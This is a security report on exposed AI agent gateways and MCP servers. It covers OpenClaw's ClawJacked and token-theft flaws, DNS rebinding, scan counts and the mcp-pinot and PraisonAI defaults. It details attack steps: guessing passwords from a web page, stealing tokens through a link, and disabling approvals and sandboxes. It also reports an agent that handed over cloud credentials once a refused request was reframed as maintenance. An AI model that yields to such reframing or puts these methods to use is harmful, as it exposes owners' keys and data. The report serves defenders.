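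The client at the second-busiest address tried to connect with an old version of the protocol. When a client connects to OpenClaw, it sends the oldest and newest protocol versions it can use. This one offered only version 1, although current releases used version 3. Fogel and Cohen interpret this as a search for releases from before January 2026, which did not yet require each device to identify itself. Such attempts take almost no effort, and decoy data can't show whether they succeed elsewhere, so Fogel and Cohen's further suggestion that attackers are finding such gateways doesn't follow.

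Fogel and Cohen also conclude that the attackers had read OpenClaw's source code, because every function they probed exists in it. Some of the traffic doesn't fit this description. One address, which sent 2% of the traffic, used a command format the gateway does not implement to call a function it does not have. Fogel and Cohen think these commands may have been written for a flaw in a different program, with OpenClaw's file locations added. The commands would have failed on a real gateway. Other visitors sent generic probes that would suit almost any unfamiliar service. It seems more likely that a few visitors knew the program well and others were adapting general tools.

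The experiment was also small. Fogel and Cohen ran one decoy for a short period and published on 29 January, without saying exactly how long it ran or how many requests it received in total, so the 67% could be a few hundred requests or a few hundred thousand. Some of the seven addresses may have belonged to other researchers, many of whom were looking for the same gateways that week.

Later evidence is mixed. CyberDesserts reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, saw 9,993 IP addresses probing port 18789 on 31 March and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use that port, so not all of these probes were aimed at OpenClaw. Decoys that imitate an OpenClaw dashboard on several domain names had much less traffic in June. James Brine's *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) lists 25 events from seven sources on 4 June, including 24 generic probes and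 no login attempts. On 15 June, James Brine recorded six events, all generic. Interest in OpenClaw may have faded by then, or dashboards on domain names may attract different visitors from a bare gateway port.

### What a caller could take, and whether anyone has

Anyone who got past a gateway's login, or found a gateway without one, could take the stored keys and the owner's conversations. Fogel and Cohen consider losing the conversations possibly worse, since an owner can replace a stolen key but can't make leaked messages private again.

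Leaving a key out of the configuration file doesn't necessarily protect it. Cruz asked the agent on his own test gateway for its configuration, and the reply did not include his Anthropic key. When he asked again, the agent ran commands, searched files and environment variables, and found the key for him.

Researchers have also reached real owners' data. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes a case dated 25 January in which a researcher read credentials from exposed gateways. The researcher also gained root access (full administrator rights) inside a container by sending instructions through the chat interface. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* identifies the researcher as O'Reilly and classifies the case as an exercise. The other three OpenClaw cases MITRE investigated were also researchers' findings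 or demonstrations.

Whether criminals have done the same is less clear. No public account appears to identify an owner whose data a thief took through an exposed OpenClaw gateway. Several reports claim or imply such thefts, but the evidence behind them is weak:

- Çelebi (2026) writes that hackers had compromised more than 28,000 systems. This seems to be SecurityScorecard's count of 28,663 exposed addresses.
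- The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) contains an AI-generated summary claiming confirmed exploitation and data breaches. It names no victim, and the explanation below it refers to demonstrations by researchers.
- SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A link of this kind doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. On a rented server, for instance, the activity might date from a previous customer.

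Turner's own remarks were more cautious. He said many adversaries would want to target the exposed gateways "if they aren't already", and predicted that somebody would try to turn the gateways into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

HackingPassion also cites research by the security firm Hudson Rock showing that password-stealing malware had begun to look for OpenClaw's files. This malware reads them from a computer it has already infected, so it doesn't need an exposed gateway.

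The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A stranger who reads the settings through an open gateway uses the same functions as the owner, and SecurityScorecard warns that abuse of an agent can blend into its normal activity. An owner might first learn of a theft when someone uses a stolen key elsewhere, and might have nothing to link the theft to the gateway.

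## How a web page can reach a gateway that listens only on the user's machine

The scans behind those counts missed gateways that listened only on loopback. If the owner of such a gateway opens a stranger's web page, the page can still reach the gateway because the page's scripts run in a browser on the owner's machine.

### What the browser blocks

If a page at example.com sends an ordinary web request to a program on 127.0.0.1, the browser's same-origin policy prevents the page's script from reading the response unless the program explicitly permits it.

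With WebSocket, the server itself has to check the page's origin, which the browser sends in the `Origin` header. Luz (2026) writes in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* that most WebSocket servers don't check it.

A server that ignores the header has only the network address to tell connections apart. That address is 127.0.0.1 for both a web page in the owner's browser and the owner's command-line tool. OpenClaw's developers had met a version of this problem in January, when visitors who came through a reverse proxy appeared to be local.

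### ClawJacked: guessing the password from a web page

The best-known attack of this kind is ClawJacked, which Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) made public on 26 February. It relied on several exceptions the gateway made for local programs.

The gateway checked origins only for clients that identified themselves as the control panel or the embedded chat widget. Command-line tools and phone apps don't run in a browser, so the developers saw no need to check them. But each client reports its own type, so a hostile page could claim to be the command-line tool. The browser still sent the page's real origin, but the gateway ignored it.

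The page then had to supply the gateway's password. At the time, OpenClaw's limit on wrong guesses did not apply to loopback connections, and the gateway did not record failed guesses from them. In Luz's lab, a browser script made over 300 guesses per second, although each guess needed a new connection and a cryptographic signature.

After a correct guess, the gateway paired the page as a new device without asking the owner, because it approved local devices automatically. The page could then message the agent, read old conversations, change the configuration, schedule jobs and send commands to the owner's other paired devices. By then, unlike in January, the gateway hid stored keys when it returned its configuration. This probably didn't help much, since the attacker could ask the agent to look for keys instead. Oasis Security gives the example of an agent searching a developer's Slack history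 for keys.

### Passwords and tokens at 300 guesses a second

At 300 guesses per second, trying every password in a list of 100,000 common ones takes about 333 seconds. A random 256-bit token has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, so trying them all would take about 3.9 × 10⁷⁴ seconds, or 1.2 × 10⁶⁷ years.

| Secret | Candidates | Time to try all at 300 per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| on a list of 100 common passwords | 100 | a third of a second |
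| in a 10,000-entry dictionary | 10,000 | 33 seconds |
| in a 100,000-entry word list | 100,000 | 5.6 minutes |
| eight random lowercase letters | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 22 years |
| random 256-bit token | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁶⁷ years |

On average, an attacker would find the secret after trying about half the possible values. The token would be infeasible to guess even if the attacker could guess a million times faster.

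The row for eight random letters is a useful comparison because many people's passwords are about that long. An attacker would have to keep the page open for years to guess a password that a machine had picked at random, but only for minutes to guess one that a person chose, because people choose from a much smaller set.

The usual limit of ten failures a minute would have protected some users, but not all. An attacker could avoid the lockout by making nine guesses a minute. At that rate, the list of 100 takes eleven minutes. The 100,000-entry list takes nearly eight days, and the owner would have to keep the page open the whole time.

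### How serious ClawJacked was

Oasis Security wrote that any website could take over an agent "with no plugins, extensions, or user interaction required". In its own advisory, which appears in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), OpenClaw called the flaw serious but said that the owner had to open the attacker's page and be using a password that the attacker could guess in a feasible number of attempts.

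The advisory describes more accurately who was at risk. An owner with a long random token was practically safe from guessing, and token mode had been the fallback since late January. But Cruz had found that the gateway accepted the single letter "a" as a secret, so some owners were presumably very exposed. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many owners used a password.

Oasis Security and the advisory both list version 2026.2.25 as fixed and earlier versions as affected. *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (Paganini, 2026) instead gives the fixed version as 2026.2.26, released on 26 February. This looks like a mistake, perhaps because the report came out on the 26th. The discrepancy doesn't matter for anyone who has updated since.

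An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026) states that attackers exploited the flaw in the wild and distributed malware, but this is probably wrong. Oasis Security reports only its own demonstration, and the advisory mentions no attacks. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32025*, titled with the flaw's official number, relays an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none".

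### The fix and a gap it left

The fix changed all three behaviours. The gateway now checks the origin of direct browser connections regardless of the declared client type, limits wrong guesses from browsers even on loopback, and no longer silently pairs browser clients other than the control panel. It distinguishes browsers from other programs by the `Origin` header, which browsers attach to every WebSocket request and don't let the page alter. Command-line tools normally don't send one.

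The gateway skipped the new origin check when a request carried proxy headers. According to OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), if the gateway relied on a trusted proxy to identify users, a hostile page in a user's browser could connect through that proxy, take on the user's identity and get administrator rights. The project fixed this in version 2026.3.11, and the gateway now checks browser origins with or without those headers.

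OpenClaw's optional Browser Relay, which works with a browser extension, was easier to attack than the gateway because its WebSocket address on loopback required no token. OSV's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026) records that websites could use it to steal session cookies (which keep a user logged in to a site) and run scripts in other tabs. The flaw affected versions from 2026.1.20 until the fix in 2026.2.1, and only users who had installed and enabled the extension.

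### CVE-2026-25253: a link that gave away the token

ClawJacked is CVE-2026-32025 (GitLab, *CVE-2026-32025*, 2026). People sometimes confuse it with CVE-2026-25253, an earlier flaw that also began with a hostile web page. In the earlier attack, the owner's control panel sent the gateway's token to the attacker, who didn't have to guess it, so a 256-bit token was no safer than a short one.

The control panel is a web page that runs in the owner's browser and stores the token there. It could take the gateway's address from the link that opened it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the panel did not check this address. It connected as soon as it loaded and sent the stored token in its first message. If the link pointed to an attacker's server, that server received the token.

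An attacker could then log in to any gateway with a public address. Attacking a gateway on loopback took another step, because the attacker had the token but no way to connect. According to GitLab's entry, loopback gateways were vulnerable because the owner's browser made the outbound connection, but this explains only how the token was stolen.

*1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026), by one of the flaw's finders, explains the rest. (RCE stands for remote code execution, or running commands on someone else's machine.) The gateway accepted WebSocket connections from any site, so the hostile page could connect to it from inside the owner's browser and log in with the stolen token. The token also let its holder change the gateway's safety settings. In depthfirst's demonstration, the page turned off command approvals and the sandbox, then ran a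 command on the owner's machine.

depthfirst describes the origin check as missing, whereas Luz found one for two types of client a few weeks later. Either the project added the partial check in between or depthfirst had connected as one of the exempt types.

Version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, contains the fix, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The panel now asks the owner to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. Updating does not cancel a token that has already leaked, so depthfirst also told owners to replace their tokens if they suspected a leak. GCVE (2026) shows that on 3 February CISA recorded that a working demonstration existed but recorded no attacks.

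In a related flaw, the agent's own tool calls could supply the gateway address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) links to release 2026.2.14, which apparently contains the fix.

### DNS rebinding and local MCP servers

Many developers run MCP servers on their own machines without any login because they assume only local software can connect. These servers mostly use ordinary web requests rather than WebSocket, so the same-origin policy should stop a hostile page from reading their responses, but DNS rebinding gets around the policy.

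Suppose a developer opens a page at notes.example, which first points to an attacker's server. The attacker then changes the DNS record (the entry that gives the address for a name) so that notes.example points to 127.0.0.1. When the page's script next contacts notes.example, the browser connects to the developer's machine. The scheme, host name and port are the same, so the browser treats both servers as the same origin and lets the script read the response. If an unprotected MCP server is listening on that port, the script can call its tools.

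The server can detect this from the `Host` header, which the browser sets to the name it was trying to reach and which the page can't change. The request arrives at 127.0.0.1, but the header still contains notes.example. A genuine local client would have used `localhost` or `127.0.0.1`, so a server that accepts only those names will reject the request.

The `Origin` header also identifies the page, because it contains notes.example. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the July 2026 version of the rules for MCP over the web, requires servers to check this header on every incoming connection and refuse the request if the origin is invalid. It also recommends that servers bind only to localhost when they run locally and authenticate all connections.

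Checking both headers against a fixed list is safest. Browsers can omit `Origin` from some requests that a page makes to its own site, while `Host` is always present. Comparing the headers only with each other would not protect against rebinding, because both would contain the attacker's name. OpenClaw has a setting, whose name begins with "dangerously", that makes its origin check fall back on the `Host` header.

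### The official kits left the check off

CVE-2025-49596 is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool developers run locally to test MCP servers. The tool can start other programs, and before version 0.14.1, the part that starts them accepted requests without a login. A hostile web page could use it to run commands on the developer's machine.

Most developers build MCP servers with an official kit, a library that handles the protocol for them. In December 2025 the project published advisories for the TypeScript kit (GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414*, 2025) and the Python kit (GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416*, 2025). Both kits had protection against DNS rebinding, but developers had to turn it on. The advisories apply to servers that use HTTP on localhost without authentication. They don't apply to servers that use stdio, because those servers don't open a port. The client starts the server and exchanges text with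 it directly.

The official Go kit had the same problem, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34742 Detail*. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-42559* describes it in the official Rust kit, which did not check the `Host` header at all.

| Official kit | Flaw | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414 | 1.24.0 |
| Python | CVE-2025-66416 | 1.23.0 |
| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | 1.4.0 |
| Rust | CVE-2026-42559 | 1.4.0 |

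Updating does not protect every server. In the TypeScript kit, the new default covers servers created with `createMcpExpressApp()` and bound to localhost. Developers who set up their own server with Express, a common web framework, have to add the kit's `Host` check themselves. In the Python kit, the default covers servers created with `FastMCP()` if the host setting is `127.0.0.1` or `localhost`. Developers who use the kit's lower-level parts have to configure the protection themselves.

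A tool that looks only at version numbers would therefore report some unprotected servers as fixed. The Python default also appears not to cover servers bound to 0.0.0.0, a common setting in containers. A web page open on the developer's computer can still reach such a server, and other machines may be able to reach it too.

The same mistake was still turning up in August 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* describes another Go library for MCP servers that accepted any loopback request, whatever host it named. Version 0.56.0 was the first to check the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-11624 Detail* covers a further MCP program, in which version 0.25.0 added a setting for listing permitted hosts, though this helps only operators who know they need it.

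### What browsers do now

Browser makers have been addressing the problem with a permission called Local Network Access, which requires a website to ask the user before it contacts the user's own machine or local network. Chrome 142 introduced it in October 2025, but not for WebSockets. When Luz looked in early 2026, a page could still connect to OpenClaw's port in Chrome, Edge and most Firefox setups without the user seeing anything. Safari blocked the attempt because it refuses unencrypted WebSocket connections from encrypted pages, with no exception for loopback.

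Chrome has since closed this gap. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) shows that on 19 February, a week before Oasis Security published, its developers proposed extending the permission to WebSockets. They had already postponed the change several times while they talked to people whose software depended on local WebSockets. The third reviewer approved it on 18 March for Chrome 147, which came out on 7 April, according to Google's *Chrome 147* (2026).

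Companies whose software depends on local WebSocket connections confirm the change. QZ, which makes a program that web pages contact this way, warned customers that Chrome users would now see a prompt. Visualware's *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets* reports the same behaviour in other browsers based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge.

Firefox took longer, and CyberInsider reports that the permission became the default for desktop users in version 153. Mozilla's test notes for version 154 list WebSocket coverage as new, and Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls* confirms that the finished version includes it. Luz had written that Firefox already checked WebSockets for users with the strictest tracking protection, which seems to conflict with those notes.

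In an up-to-date Chrome or Firefox, the ClawJacked page could no longer connect without asking the user for permission. This requirement should also hinder DNS rebinding, because it depends on the address the browser actually connects to, not the site's name. In Chrome, an unencrypted site can't request the permission.

The user can still click "Allow". In QZ's example, the prompt asks about access to "other apps and services on this device", and few people would connect that with their AI agent. MDN's *Local network access*, a reference for web developers, describes separate permissions for loopback and the local network. The loopback permission does not appear to be limited to one program, so a site that the user has allowed to use a label printer could presumably try to connect to the agent gateway too.

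Chromium's developers did not extend the permission to Android WebView, the component that many Android apps use to show web pages, and companies can temporarily turn the restrictions off by policy. The permission also would not have stopped the token theft in CVE-2026-25253, because the control panel connected outward to a public server. It would only have interrupted the later step, in which the hostile page connected to loopback.

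### OpenClaw's rules in October 2026

OpenClaw now handles wrong passwords sent over loopback differently if they come from a browser. It can lock a browser out, and it counts failed attempts separately for each origin, so a hostile page can use up its own attempts without locking the owner out of the control panel. An attacker with many domain names would get a new set of attempts with each one, but the pages would also have to pass the origin check. Setting the list of allowed origins to `*` lets any page pass that check, and OpenClaw advises against it outside tightly controlled local testing.

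Other programs on the machine still face only delays, which an attacker can get around by opening many connections at once, according to OpenClaw's documentation. Web pages shouldn't be able to use this workaround, because the browser's `Origin` header puts them under the stricter rule. The greater risk comes from untrusted software on the same machine, or from strangers who connect through a plain port forwarder.

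The gateway also will not start with a blank secret or one of the example values from its documentation. Its security audit warns about any token or password shorter than 24 characters, but an owner can apparently ignore the warning and use a very weak password. A random string of 24 hexadecimal digits has 2⁹⁶ possible values. Even with a thousand connections, each making 300 guesses a second, an attacker would need about 8 × 10¹⁵ years to try them all. The weakness in the delays therefore matters mainly to owners who chose a password themselves.

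## Tool servers open to the internet: the Model Context Protocol

The MCP servers in the previous section ran on developers' machines, and a hostile web page could reach them only through the developer's browser. Other MCP servers listen on public addresses, where anyone can connect directly. Researchers have counted thousands of these since mid-2025. Most of the servers they tested sent descriptions of their tools to unauthenticated clients, and some also ran the tools for them.

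### How a client finds and calls a tool

Suppose a company wants its agent to answer questions about customer orders. A developer writes an MCP server with one tool, which looks up an order by its number, and gives the server the password to the order database. The agent connects through a client, a piece of software that talks to MCP servers on the model's behalf. Until July 2026 the exchange went like this:

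1. The client sends an opening message with its name, the protocol version it wants to use and the features it supports. The server responds with the same details about itself. This is the handshake.
2. The client asks which tools exist. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the parameters it takes.
3. When the model produces a tool call, the client sends it to the server, which looks up the order and returns the result.

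The current revision of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026 and has no handshake. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), each request now carries the version and the client's capabilities. To get more information about a server first, a client can send a discovery request, which every server must support. Listing and calling tools otherwise work much as before.

The descriptions in step 2 let a model use tools that nobody programmed it to use, but they are just as useful to a stranger. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, from the cloud security company Wiz, points out that one generic client can query any MCP server. With ordinary web services, an attacker usually has to work out how each one operates.

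How a server runs determines whether a stranger can connect to it. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, explains that a stdio server exchanges messages with its client through standard input and output. It therefore has no port to connect to. A server that uses HTTP runs independently of its clients and can handle many at once, so anyone who can reach its port can send it a request.

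### What the authorisation rules require

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorisation rules. The March 2025 revision added some but made them optional (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and they are still optional in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026). HTTP servers that support authorisation should follow these rules. Servers that use stdio should instead take any credentials they need from their environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts.

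The rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without their password. In the order example, the client's first request contains no credentials, so the server refuses it with status 401 and points the client to a document that names an authorisation server, the service that handles logins. The client opens that service in the user's browser. She logs in and approves the access, and the client receives an access token, which it must include in every later request.

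The MCP server must check that each token was issued specifically for it, and it must not accept or pass on any others. Without this check, the user's token for a calendar server might also work on the order server, and whoever ran the calendar server could use it there.

Tokens can also have scopes, which limit what the holder may do. A token might let the client read files but not change them, and the server should respond with status 403 if the client tries to change one. OpenClaw's shared secret, by contrast, gives every holder full operator rights.

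All of this applies only if a developer chooses to support authorisation. The separate rules for HTTP recommend authentication for all connections but don't require it, so a server that lets anyone connect still complies.

### What the scans counted

The security company Knostic published one of the first surveys in July 2025. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes how the company's researchers used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find likely MCP servers and then tried a handshake with them. They identified 1,862 servers and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools without requiring credentials. The researchers never called a tool, because that could have changed the owner's data or run up a bill.

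In December 2025 Bitsight reported about 1,000 servers with no authorisation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Some offered tools for running commands inside a company's containers or sending bulk WhatsApp messages. The difference from Knostic's higher figure isn't evidence of a decline, because the two companies searched in different ways and Bitsight counted only servers that had accepted a connection without authentication.

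The largest count is in Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, which gives 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses as of 28 April 2026.

| Source | Date | Result | What the researchers tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldberg (Knostic) | July 2025 | 1,862 servers; all of the 119 checked listed their tools | handshake, tool list |
| SiliconANGLE (Bitsight) | December 2025 | about 1,000 servers without authorisation | handshake, and in many cases tool list |
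| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 services, of which 11,379 listed at least one tool | handshake, tool list |
| Wiz | undated | about 70% of exposed servers listed their tools, and about 42% returned real data | tool list, calls to some tools |

Censys had been collecting this data for only four days. By 6 May its total was over 21,000, but the scanner was probably still finding servers that already existed, since the real number is unlikely to have grown by two-thirds in just over a week.

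The count also treats every service separately, even though one address had 177 of them and 319 services with identical tools belonged to a single family of local "Civic Agent Network" servers. Some services were probably decoys. Censys found what looked like a company's production database settings and API keys on 18 hosts, and concluded that somebody had most likely made them up to attract attackers.

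Censys put 687 services in a category it calls system control, which covers running commands and managing processes. It sorted the services by matching their tool names against patterns, so the count is based on what the tools appear to do. About 90 services had tools with names such as `run_command`. One server, apparently on a personal laptop, advertised a full command shell and access to the clipboard. Like Knostic, Censys did not call any tools, so it can't tell how many of the 687 would have carried out a stranger's command.

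Two of the reports seem to disagree about which protocol version most servers use. Censys found that 89.4% used the March 2025 version, while Wiz writes that nearly all the servers it found still run the original 2024 version, which predates the authorisation rules. The handshake may explain the difference, because Model Context Protocol (2025) requires a server to respond with the version the client requests, if the server supports it. A scanner that requests the 2024 version will get it from any server that still supports it, however recent the server is. The two scanners probably requested different versions, and neither result shows how many servers were too old to support a login.

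### What 119 out of 119 can establish

Knostic's result looks close to proof that MCP servers don't ask for credentials. If a share *p* of servers refused to list their tools to strangers, the chance that a random sample of 119 would include none of them is (1 − *p*)¹¹⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.5%. The statistical rule of three gives roughly the same upper limit, 3/*n* after *n* tries without an exception, or 3/119 here. With 95% confidence, more than 97% of the servers in the group Knostic sampled from would list their tools to strangers.

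Knostic's method probably missed servers that follow the authorisation rules. It confirmed that a machine was an MCP server by sending a handshake without credentials and checking for a valid response, and a server that follows the rules refuses that first request. If 3,000 MCP servers had been online and 1,138 of them had required credentials, Knostic would still have found 1,862 and all of its 119 might still have been open, but the share of open servers would have been 62%.

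The sample does support the narrower claim that in mid-2025, servers that completed a handshake with an unknown client nearly always listed their tools too. Even this may not hold generally. About 91% of the services that Censys reached nine months later listed a tool. The others completed the handshake but listed none, either because they required a login first or because they had no tools to offer. If the true share in Knostic's group had also been 91%, the chance of getting 119 out of 119 would have been about one in 75,000. The two companies must have looked at rather different sets of servers, or Knostic's 119 were not a random sample.

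Wiz's figure of 70% is perhaps the best available estimate, because it seems to include servers that refused access. Wiz reports that 80% of cloud environments contain MCP and that about one in six of those exposes at least one server, which suggests that Wiz started from what companies had installed. But it doesn't explain how it found the exposed servers, and companies that use a cloud security product may be more careful than average.

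A future survey could also count the servers that refuse clients without a token. Under the current rules, a server that requires a token should point the client to its login information, and a scanner could look for that pointer. Other web services use the same standard, so the researchers would still need a way to distinguish MCP servers from those services. They will also have to change how they search, because a server that supports only the July 2026 revision may not respond to the old handshake.

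### From listing a tool to running it

A server can show its tools to everyone and still require a login to run them, so the evidence doesn't fully support Goldberg's claim that none of the servers Knostic found was secure. Some owners also want strangers to use their tools. Censys found 69 services called "weather" and 262 called "news-extractor", and a stranger asking for a forecast seems unlikely to do harm.

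Unlike the other companies, Wiz called some of the tools. Out of every 100 exposed servers, about 70 listed their tools to an anonymous caller, 42 returned real data and 10 gave access to a sensitive system. Those 10 are the most worrying, since real data can be as harmless as a weather forecast. To avoid doing damage, Wiz did not try any tools that create, change or delete records, so it doesn't know how many of those would have worked.

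### Servers that lend out stored credentials

The more serious cases Wiz describes are mostly servers that act as privileged proxies. In the order example, the database rejects anyone without the password. But the MCP server has the password, and if it doesn't check who is calling it, a stranger can request any customer's order. The server then logs in to the database, runs the search and returns the result. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who has none.

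One server that Wiz found returned a named person's retirement-account balance without a login. Another gave access to a company's issue tracker, which held security cases and passwords that developers had written into their code. A third let any caller query every database attached to a business reporting system. Some of the servers belonged to Fortune 500 companies.

The owner is unlikely to notice, because the database receives a correct password and a well-formed request from the usual machine, as it would if an employee had asked. There are no failed logins to set off an alarm.

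Some servers have a second AI agent behind the tool, with its own command-line access. A request to such a tool is a prompt, and only the agent's model decides whether to carry it out. In one of Wiz's tests, an agent refused a direct request for cloud credentials but provided them after the researchers described the same action as routine maintenance. The credentials came from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a rented machine can get temporary keys. Outsiders can't reach that address directly, so this was also server-side request forgery.

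Authentication would stop anonymous callers in all of these cases. Wiz also recommends restricting the account that the MCP server uses. If the order server's database account can read only the order table, a stranger who gets in can't read payroll.

### The Apache Pinot server

Apache Pinot is a database for analysing data, such as user activity, as it comes in. The company StarTree publishes mcp-pinot, an MCP server that lets agents query Pinot. OSV's *CVE-2026-49257* reports that, by default, versions up to 3.0.1 used HTTP, listened on 0.0.0.0 and required no authentication.

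Suppose an analyst installs one of these versions on an office server and gives it her company's Pinot login. A stranger who can reach the port, from the office network or from the internet if the firewall allows it, can then call the MCP server's tools. If he requests a table of user activity, the MCP server uses the company's login to fetch it from Pinot, so he doesn't need the password. He could also alter the database, because the tools included some that create schemas and change table settings.

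According to Akamai, the internet services company whose researchers found the flaw, before running a query the server checked only that it began with the word SELECT, as queries that read data do. This check did not cover who sent the query or which table it requested.

The flaw has the maximum severity score, 10.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* rates it as easy for a stranger to exploit over the network, without an account or any action by the owner. It also rates the "scope" as changed, because the flaw was in the MCP server but the damage, done through the borrowed login, was to Pinot, a separate system with its own security. If the damage had stopped at the MCP server, the same ratings would have produced 9.8.

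Akamai lists versions 1.1.0 and earlier as affected, but the OSV entry gives 3.1.0 as the first fixed version. Akamai's researchers contacted StarTree on 30 September 2025, and two weeks later the project added optional OAuth, which Akamai says lowered the severity. OAuth was off by default, so anyone who installed a newer version and didn't change the settings was still exposed. The OSV entry is therefore the better one to follow.

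In that version the server listens on 127.0.0.1 by default and won't accept any other address for HTTP unless the operator turns on OAuth, according to a copy of the advisory from Endor Labs, a software security company. The server also properly analyses each query to make sure it is a single read-only statement.

Akamai's researchers found the mcp-pinot flaw during a review of about 300 official MCP servers. They also reported flaws in two other projects:

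- The server for Apache Doris, another database, did require a login, but it failed to check one of the values a caller could supply, so somebody with access to a connected client could run their own database commands (CVE-2025-66335). This affects version 0.6 and earlier, and Apache issued a patch on 30 December 2025.
- One of Alibaba's servers for its RDS database service gave descriptions of database tables to anyone who could connect (CVE-2026-9680). Alibaba decided not to fix it, and Akamai lists all versions as affected.

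The count of three projects out of 300 may be too low, because the researchers relied on an automated tool to find candidates and the number it missed is unknown.

### Who else is scanning

Others besides the companies that publish surveys are scanning for MCP servers. Santander Pelaez (2026) analyzed 14 days of logs from one small web host in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, a diary entry for the SANS Internet Storm Center, whose volunteers track attacks. The host had a few low-traffic sites, including one built with WordPress, and no MCP server, yet 49 addresses sent it valid MCP handshakes. No other kind of probe in his data came from so many addresses.

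The same logs contained requests for files where AI coding assistants keep their settings and credentials. Developers sometimes upload these files to a public website by accident. The files can contain the addresses of MCP servers and occasionally the keys to them, in which case requiring a login wouldn't protect the server.

Santander Pelaez concludes that this was a broad, distributed scan and not the work of one researcher. That seems likely, but some of the 49 addresses may not have belonged to attackers. Censys had begun its own MCP scans in April, other companies run similar ones, and one person can rent many addresses. The host had no MCP server to respond, so the logs contain no evidence of what any of the visitors would have done next. Who they were may matter little to an operator. If a small website with nothing to find gets this many handshakes, a newly installed MCP server on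 a public address will probably receive its first one within days.

### Should authorisation stay optional?

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the choice to developers. A stdio server has no port, and the program that starts it already runs with the user's rights, so a login would add little. A server that offers only public information, like the weather, has little to protect beyond its running costs. Wiz, which is otherwise critical, accepts that many servers allow anonymous access by design. In its own guide, the project also calls authorisation "strongly recommended" for servers that handle personal data such as emails or documents (Model Context Protocol).

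Other operators handle logins outside the MCP server, usually in a reverse proxy or a cloud platform. The July 2026 revision makes this easier by requiring each HTTP request to name its method in the headers, along with the tool if the request is a tool call. A proxy can then allow some tools and block others without reading the whole message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A caller might try to get past the proxy by naming a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the message, so the server must reject any request in which the two don't match (Model Context Protocol). Companies can also keep the server off the internet. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a preview of tunnels that connect Claude models to MCP servers on a private network, so the servers don't need a public address.

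These arguments are weak because they depend on how someone uses a server, which the developer doesn't know when choosing the defaults. An operator can move a server from loopback to a public address with one setting. If the developer expected a proxy in front of the server, it will usually work just as well without one, so the operator gets no warning that the proxy is missing. In mcp-pinot, OAuth was available for months while the default installation let anyone connect.

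Making authorisation mandatory in the protocol would probably help less than it sounds, because nobody checks whether a server follows the rules before it goes online, and older servers would stay as they are. Safer defaults in the software look more promising. OpenClaw and mcp-pinot now both refuse to start on a non-loopback address until the operator has set up a login. This rule doesn't affect local use, and an operator with a proxy on the same machine can leave the server on loopback behind it. The operator of a public weather server would need a way to turn the rule off, but doing so would be a deliberate choice. The rule doesn't stop a proxy from forwarding unchecked requests from the internet, as happened with OpenClaw in January.

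## Agent servers shipped without a login: PraisonAI and Flowise

By default, mcp-pinot let strangers use its operator's database login. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several AI agents together, had a similar default that let strangers start the agents.

### A login check that let everyone through

PraisonAI comes with an older API server that lets other software use its agents over the network. The server's source code turned authentication off and left the token empty, according to OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026). The server still ran a login check on each request, but the check let everyone through because authentication was off. Any caller could list the configured agents and start their workflow, the series of tasks the operator had written in `agents.yaml`.

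If the operator launched the server directly, it listened on 0.0.0.0. The flaw, CVE-2026-44338, affects versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and version 4.6.34 fixes it. The Hacker News (2026) credits the researcher Shmulik Cohen with finding it.

PraisonAI already had a safer, newer command that serves agents on 127.0.0.1 and can require a key. But the project recommended 0.0.0.0 with authentication off in its sample configuration for deploying an API server. The configuration included no warning to operators about this, according to *CVE-2026-44338*, Clark's (2026) report for the cloud security company Sysdig.

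### Two workflows, two kinds of harm

The server required each request to start the workflow to contain a message, but ignored the message and ran the workflow as written. A stranger could start the agents but not tell them what to do, so the harm depended on what the operator had set up.

Suppose a marketing team's workflow summarizes public news headlines. A stranger who runs it learns nothing secret, but the team pays for the model. If each run costs five cents and the stranger starts one every second, the bill comes to $4,320 a day.

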